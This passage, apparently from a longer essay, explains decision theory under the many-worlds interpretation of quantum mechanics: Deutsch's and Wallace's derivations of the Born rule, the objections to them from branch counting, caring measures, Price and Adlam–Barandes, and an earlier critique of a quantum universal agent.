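For that, Perrier would need to prove that the agent's beliefs approach the truth. The paper states a convergence theorem, under which the average distance between the agent's beliefs and the true state would shrink at least as fast as 1/√*t* after *t* steps, so four times as much data would halve the bound. But it describes the proof as an open question and gives only a sketch, which adds up the improvements from each step and notes that their total can't exceed the initial error. That would also be true of a learner that never improved, so it isn't enough to prove convergence.

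Perrier uses the Kochen–Specker theorem to prove a limit on what the agent can know in advance. The theorem concerns quantum systems with three or more levels. For certain sets of yes-or-no measurements on such a system, it is impossible to fix every answer beforehand unless some answers depend on which other measurements accompany them. Perrier concludes that, in an environment with this property, no model can predict everything the agent might see by giving each measurement a fixed answer that is the same whichever measurements accompany it.

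A utility function over histories still works on a quantum computer, because a history records which measurement the program chose as well as the result. De Blanc worried that a utility function based on perceptions leaves out the facts behind them. But a designer can't always set utility to 1 if a property held, whether or not anyone measured it, because there may be no consistent way to say when it held. For such properties, the designer has to value either the results of particular measurements or the state as a whole, using a formula such as Tr(ρU).

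Perrier also argues that a quantum agent could score higher than any reasonably fast classical one in some environments. His example is an experiment that sends identical photons through a network of mirrors and beam splitters and records where they come out. The argument depends on the unproved belief that predicting the results closely enough takes a classical computer exponential time. But in environments with little entanglement, a classical agent could come close to the quantum agent's score.

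Nobody could build the ideal agent in either case, because K is uncomputable. Perrier also notes that even a modest number of reliable qubits would require millions of physical ones. He leaves open whether, on a many-worlds reading, the agent would be maximising its expected reward over possible trajectories or over branches that all occur.

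## Weighing outcomes if every quantum outcome occurs

In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible result of a measurement occurs. If he is right, no result happens instead of another, so it is unclear what the probabilities in an expected utility calculation represent.

Everett applied the rule for how unmeasured quantum systems change to everything, including observers. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, illustrates this with a cat in a superposition of alive and dead. An observer who looks at a living cat sees it alive, and one who looks at a dead cat sees it dead. Because quantum operations are linear, looking at the superposition puts the observer into a superposition too, with a living cat seen in one part and a dead cat in the other. The surroundings soon become entangled with the cat as well. This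 process, *decoherence*, leaves the two parts with almost no effect on each other. Everett's followers call such parts *branches*, or worlds.

A branch's *weight* is the square of its amplitude's size. If only one result occurs, the Born rule gives each possible result a probability equal to its weight. On Everett's view, every result with a nonzero weight is certain to occur.

Suppose a program measures a qubit. The result "up" has weight 2/3 and utility 9, and "down" has weight 1/3 and utility 0. The usual expected utility is 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 0 = 6. An Everettian can do the same sum but needs a reason to multiply by the weights, because both results occur, each in its own branch, and treating the two branches equally gives 4.5.

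### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to find that reason in decision theory. He imagined a rational agent who accepts quantum mechanics without the Born rule, and asked how much it would value a game whose payoff depends on a measurement. The *value* of a game is the certain payoff that the agent finds exactly as good. Besides transitive preferences, Deutsch assumed three rules:

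- Additivity: two payoffs are worth the same as one payoff equal to their sum.
- Substitutability: replacing part of a game with something of equal value leaves the game's value unchanged.
- The zero-sum rule: if a game is worth V, taking the other side of it, so that every payoff changes sign, is worth −V.

Suppose the outcomes "up" and "down" have equal amplitudes. Let V be the value of a game that pays 9 for "up" and 0 for "down", and let W be the value of the same game with the payoffs swapped.

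1. Subtract 9 from both payoffs in the original game. It now pays 0 for "up" and −9 for "down", and by additivity it is worth V − 9.
2. Someone who takes the other side of the swapped game gets the same payoffs, which are worth −W.
3. So V − 9 = −W, which means that V + W = 9.
4. The amplitudes are equal, so swapping the payoffs makes no difference. Therefore V = W = 4.5.

Deutsch handles unequal amplitudes by splitting the outcome with the larger weight. In the game with weights 2/3 and 1/3, the agent makes another measurement after "up", with equal amplitudes for gaining 1 and losing 1. This side bet is worth 0, so it doesn't change the value of the game. The game now has three results with equal amplitudes, which pay 10, 8 and 0.

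We can find the value *v* of the three-way game, which pays 10, 8 or 0 with equal amplitudes, by adding a fourth result that has the same amplitude and pays *v*. The enlarged game is still worth *v*, because the original game and the new payoff are each worth *v*. A game with four equal amplitudes is worth the average of its payoffs, since we can build it from two-way games. So (10 + 8 + 0 + *v*)/4 = *v*, which gives *v* = 6, the same value the Born rule gives.

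The same method works for any weights that are fractions. For other weights, Deutsch compares the game with slightly better and slightly worse games whose weights are fractions. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) finds this step problematic, but argues that Deutsch's derivation also tacitly assumes non-negativity, which is enough to secure the result.

Line 4 of the equal-amplitude argument is a more serious weakness. Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, point out that Deutsch's notation gave the original and swapped games the same name, which hid the assumption that they have the same value. Lines 1 to 3 would also hold if "up" always happened, since V would be 9 and W would be 0. If we assumed that swapping made no difference for *unequal* amplitudes, the same steps would give 4.5 whatever the weights were. Barnum and colleagues consider that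 assumption as justified at that stage as the one for equal amplitudes, because nothing has yet connected amplitudes with probabilities.

They prefer a theorem that Andrew Gleason proved in 1957. Suppose the probabilities of the results of every measurement add up to 1, and a result's probability doesn't depend on which other results the measurement could have given. For systems with at least three levels, the probabilities must then follow the Born rule. But Gleason's theorem assumes that results have probabilities, which Everett's view puts in doubt.

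### Wallace's axioms

David Wallace rebuilt the argument so that line 4 follows from stated axioms. He gave a formal version in a 2010 book chapter, whose preprint is Wallace (2009), *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, and defended the approach at length in his book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). Some of his axioms concern which options exist. For example, the agent can split a branch into others with any weights, and can erase the record of a result while keeping the reward. The rest concern its preferences:

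- Ordering: the agent can rank all its options, and the ranking is transitive.
- Diachronic consistency: if its future selves in every branch would prefer one continuation to another, the agent prefers it now.
- Microstate indifference: the agent doesn't care about microscopic differences within the same large-scale state.
- Branching indifference: the agent doesn't care whether a branch splits, if the reward stays the same in every part.
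- State supervenience: the agent's preferences depend only on the physical states that its options produce in its own branch, however someone describes those options.
- Continuity: a small enough change to the options doesn't reverse a strict preference.

We can derive line 4 as follows. Suppose that after each game, the agent's future selves erase the record of "up" or "down" and keep only the reward. By branching indifference, they don't mind doing this, so by diachronic consistency, the agent doesn't mind in advance. If the amplitudes are equal, both games then end in the same physical state, an equal superposition of "reward" and "no reward". By state supervenience, the two games are equally good.

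This step relies on Everett's claim that all the results are real. If only one occurred, the superposition would not specify which, and the games could differ in which result occurred.

If the "up" branch has weight 2/3 and the other has weight 1/3, the agent can split the "up" branch into two branches of weight 1/3 that both give a reward of 9. Branching indifference and diachronic consistency imply that this doesn't change the value of the game. The three branches now have equal weight and give rewards of 9, 9 and 0, so the game is as good as any other in which 9 has a total weight of 2/3 and 0 has the rest. Wallace then defines utilities with weights, as von Neumann and Morgenstern defined them with probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 9, a guaranteed reward that is as good as this game has a utility of 6.

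The full theorem states that an agent who meets the axioms always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, calculated with the Born weights. Someone who accepts the theorem therefore makes the same choices as someone who believes that only one outcome occurs and uses the Born rule for its probability. A designer can use the same utility function for both views.

Mandolesi (2015), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, checked and reorganised the proof, found some formal problems and suggested corrections. The sequel, Mandolesi (2018), criticised the axioms and the concepts behind them, and denied that the theorem shows it would be rational to follow the Born rule. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) argues more generally that Wallace proves only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, so we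 still have to decide whether to accept them.

### Counting branches

An agent that counts branches equally gets a different value for the game each time a branch splits, even if nobody's reward changes.

| Branches | Payoffs | Value by equal counting | Value by the Born rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two | 9, 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| "Up" splits in two | 9, 9, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| "Down" splits in two | 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 6 |
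| "Up" splits in ten | ten of 9, one of 0 | 8.2 | 6 |

Branching indifference, together with diachronic consistency, excludes equal counting. The future self who has 9 gains nothing from splitting its branch, but an agent that counts branches would give up as much as 1.5 beforehand to make sure that it did. (The two methods agree in the second row only because that split happens to make the three weights equal.)

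One could reject branching indifference and say that two people with 9 are better than one. Wallace replies that the number of branches isn't a real quantity. Describing the same state in finer detail can turn 100 branches into 10,000, and the ratio of "up" to "down" branches can change greatly too. Branching also happens constantly, whatever the agent does, so no agent could act on a preference about it. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to count branches in the physical world, but it also means that the clear numbers in the table exist only in a simplified model.

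Equal counting also conflicts with experiments. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) explains that almost all observers see the Born rule fail after many measurements if we count each observer equally. For example, if we measure 100 qubits with weights of 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down", about 96% of the possible sequences contain between 40 and 60 "ups", whereas the Born rule predicts about 67.

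Other ways of counting may do better. According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), Simon Saunders proposed in 2021 that branches with equal amplitudes are equally probable. That would give "up" two branches for every "down" branch. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) instead derives the Born weights by requiring that weights stay stable when we describe records in finer detail, without any axioms about rational choice. An agent would still need a reason to let these weights guide its decisions.

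### Caring about the other branches

An agent who knows that every result will occur seems to have nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement. Hilary Greaves accepted this in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* (2004), but still thought decision theory was the right approach. She treated the weights not as chances but as a *caring measure*, which gives how much the agent cares about its future self in each branch. In our example, the agent cares twice as much about the future self with 9 as about the one with 0, so the expected utility is still 6.

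If the weights represent care, we need a reason why an agent must distribute its care in this way. The philosopher David Albert offered a deliberately silly counterexample in which the agent multiplies each branch's weight by its body mass there, because there is "more of" the agent in branches where it is heavier. Suppose "up" and "down" have equal weights and the agent will weigh 90 kg after winning 9 and 60 kg after winning nothing. It then values the game at 9 × 90/150 = 5.4 instead of 4.5. Wallace objects that this agent would want the winner to overeat and the loser to diet, although neither of them would want to, which violates diachronic consistency.

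Price (2008) raises a more serious objection in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. He argues that Everett's view gives agents something new to have preferences about, because the other branches are real. An agent might care how rewards are spread across branches, and might refuse, for example, to let one future self suffer so that the others benefit.

Wallace replies that a suitable utility function can express much of this. If suffering has a utility of −1,000, a game that yields a utility of 9 with weight 0.99 and causes suffering with weight 0.01 is worth about −1.1, so the agent refuses it. An agent that would refuse the game no matter how small the weight of the suffering violates continuity.

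But some preferences about how payoffs are spread across branches don't fit any utility function over payoffs. For example, an agent might average its payoffs by branch weight, then subtract 2 if they differ between branches.

| Option | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in every branch | 5 | 5 |
| 9 with weight 2/3, otherwise 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 with weight 1/2, otherwise 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 with weight 1/3, otherwise 0 | 3 | 1 |

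The agent prefers the certain 5 to the game with weights 2/3 and 1/3. The last two options are the same two, each mixed half and half with a payoff of 0, but between these the agent prefers the one with 9. This violates the independence axiom, as the preferences between gambles on $100 and $150 did, so no expected-utility function represents both preferences.

Wallace's axioms exclude this agent. Suppose a measurement first produces two branches of equal weight. One pays 0, and in the other the agent's future self can choose between the certain 5 and the game. Before the measurement, the agent wants its future self to choose the game. If the future self considers only its own branch, it takes the 5, which violates diachronic consistency. If it also counts the branch that pays 0, it follows the plan, but its preferences then depend on more than its own branch, which violates state supervenience.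 Price can reply that the dispute is about whether to care about other branches. Caring about people who exist but whom we can't affect doesn't seem obviously irrational.

Wallace also discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in half the branches and history in the other half. As with the mother who wanted a coin toss, a utility function can represent this preference if the outcomes include the split. Wallace argues that the future self studying history will want to switch to physics, which violates diachronic consistency, unless that self values history more as part of the split.

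### Whether anything justifies the axioms

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, ask why an agent in Everett's universe should follow axioms of rationality. We can't give the usual answer, that following them makes success more likely, until we have derived probabilities. Some branches contain agents who constantly violate the axioms and still prosper, and without probabilities we can't dismiss these agents as improbable. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what his instincts tell him.

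The argument from exploitation has the same problem. A money pump is supposed to guarantee a loss, but in some branches the trader inexplicably fails to collect. Everettians could reply that those branches have tiny weights, but that helps only if we already have a reason to ignore such branches.

Wallace's defence of diachronic consistency partly avoids this criticism, because it doesn't rely on success being likely. He argues that branching happens so often that an agent generally in conflict with its future selves couldn't carry out any plan. But this argument supports only some of his axioms, and an agent could still tolerate an occasional conflict.

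Everettians also point out that the one-outcome view has a similar gap. Price quotes the philosopher David Papineau, who observed in 1996 that there is no agreed justification for letting objective probabilities guide our choices even if only one outcome occurs. Price doesn't accept the comparison, because he thinks of a probability as a guide to decisions under uncertainty, as a map is a guide to finding water, and so using it that way needs no further justification. Everettians first have to show that their agent has something to be uncertain about.

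Baxter (2026) offers an answer in *Does Probability Require a Single History?* Suppose an observer sleeps through a measurement and wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. Each room has a sealed envelope containing the result. On Everett's view, there is now an observer in each room. Both know that both results occurred, but neither knows which result is in their own envelope. Baxter compares this to dealing one ace to each of four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1/4 chance of getting it.

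Baxter adds the Born rule to Everett's theory as a postulate about the records that an observer's future selves will have, rather than deriving it from this example. He notes that theories with one outcome also postulate it. He also points out that even if rational agents must use the Born weights, it doesn't follow that the weights are objective probabilities. *One world versus many* (2009) credits Albert with the similar point that a good reason to act as if the world were a certain way doesn't show that it is that way.

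Adlam and Barandes reject any such postulate because, in modern versions of Everett's view, branches and observers emerge from the underlying quantum state, so a basic law can't assign them extra properties. They compare such a postulate to deriving tables and chairs from chemistry and then adding an axiom that they are all yellow. But if Baxter's postulate is legitimate, the program in our example can value its measurement at 6 without relying on branching indifference, as long as it maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.
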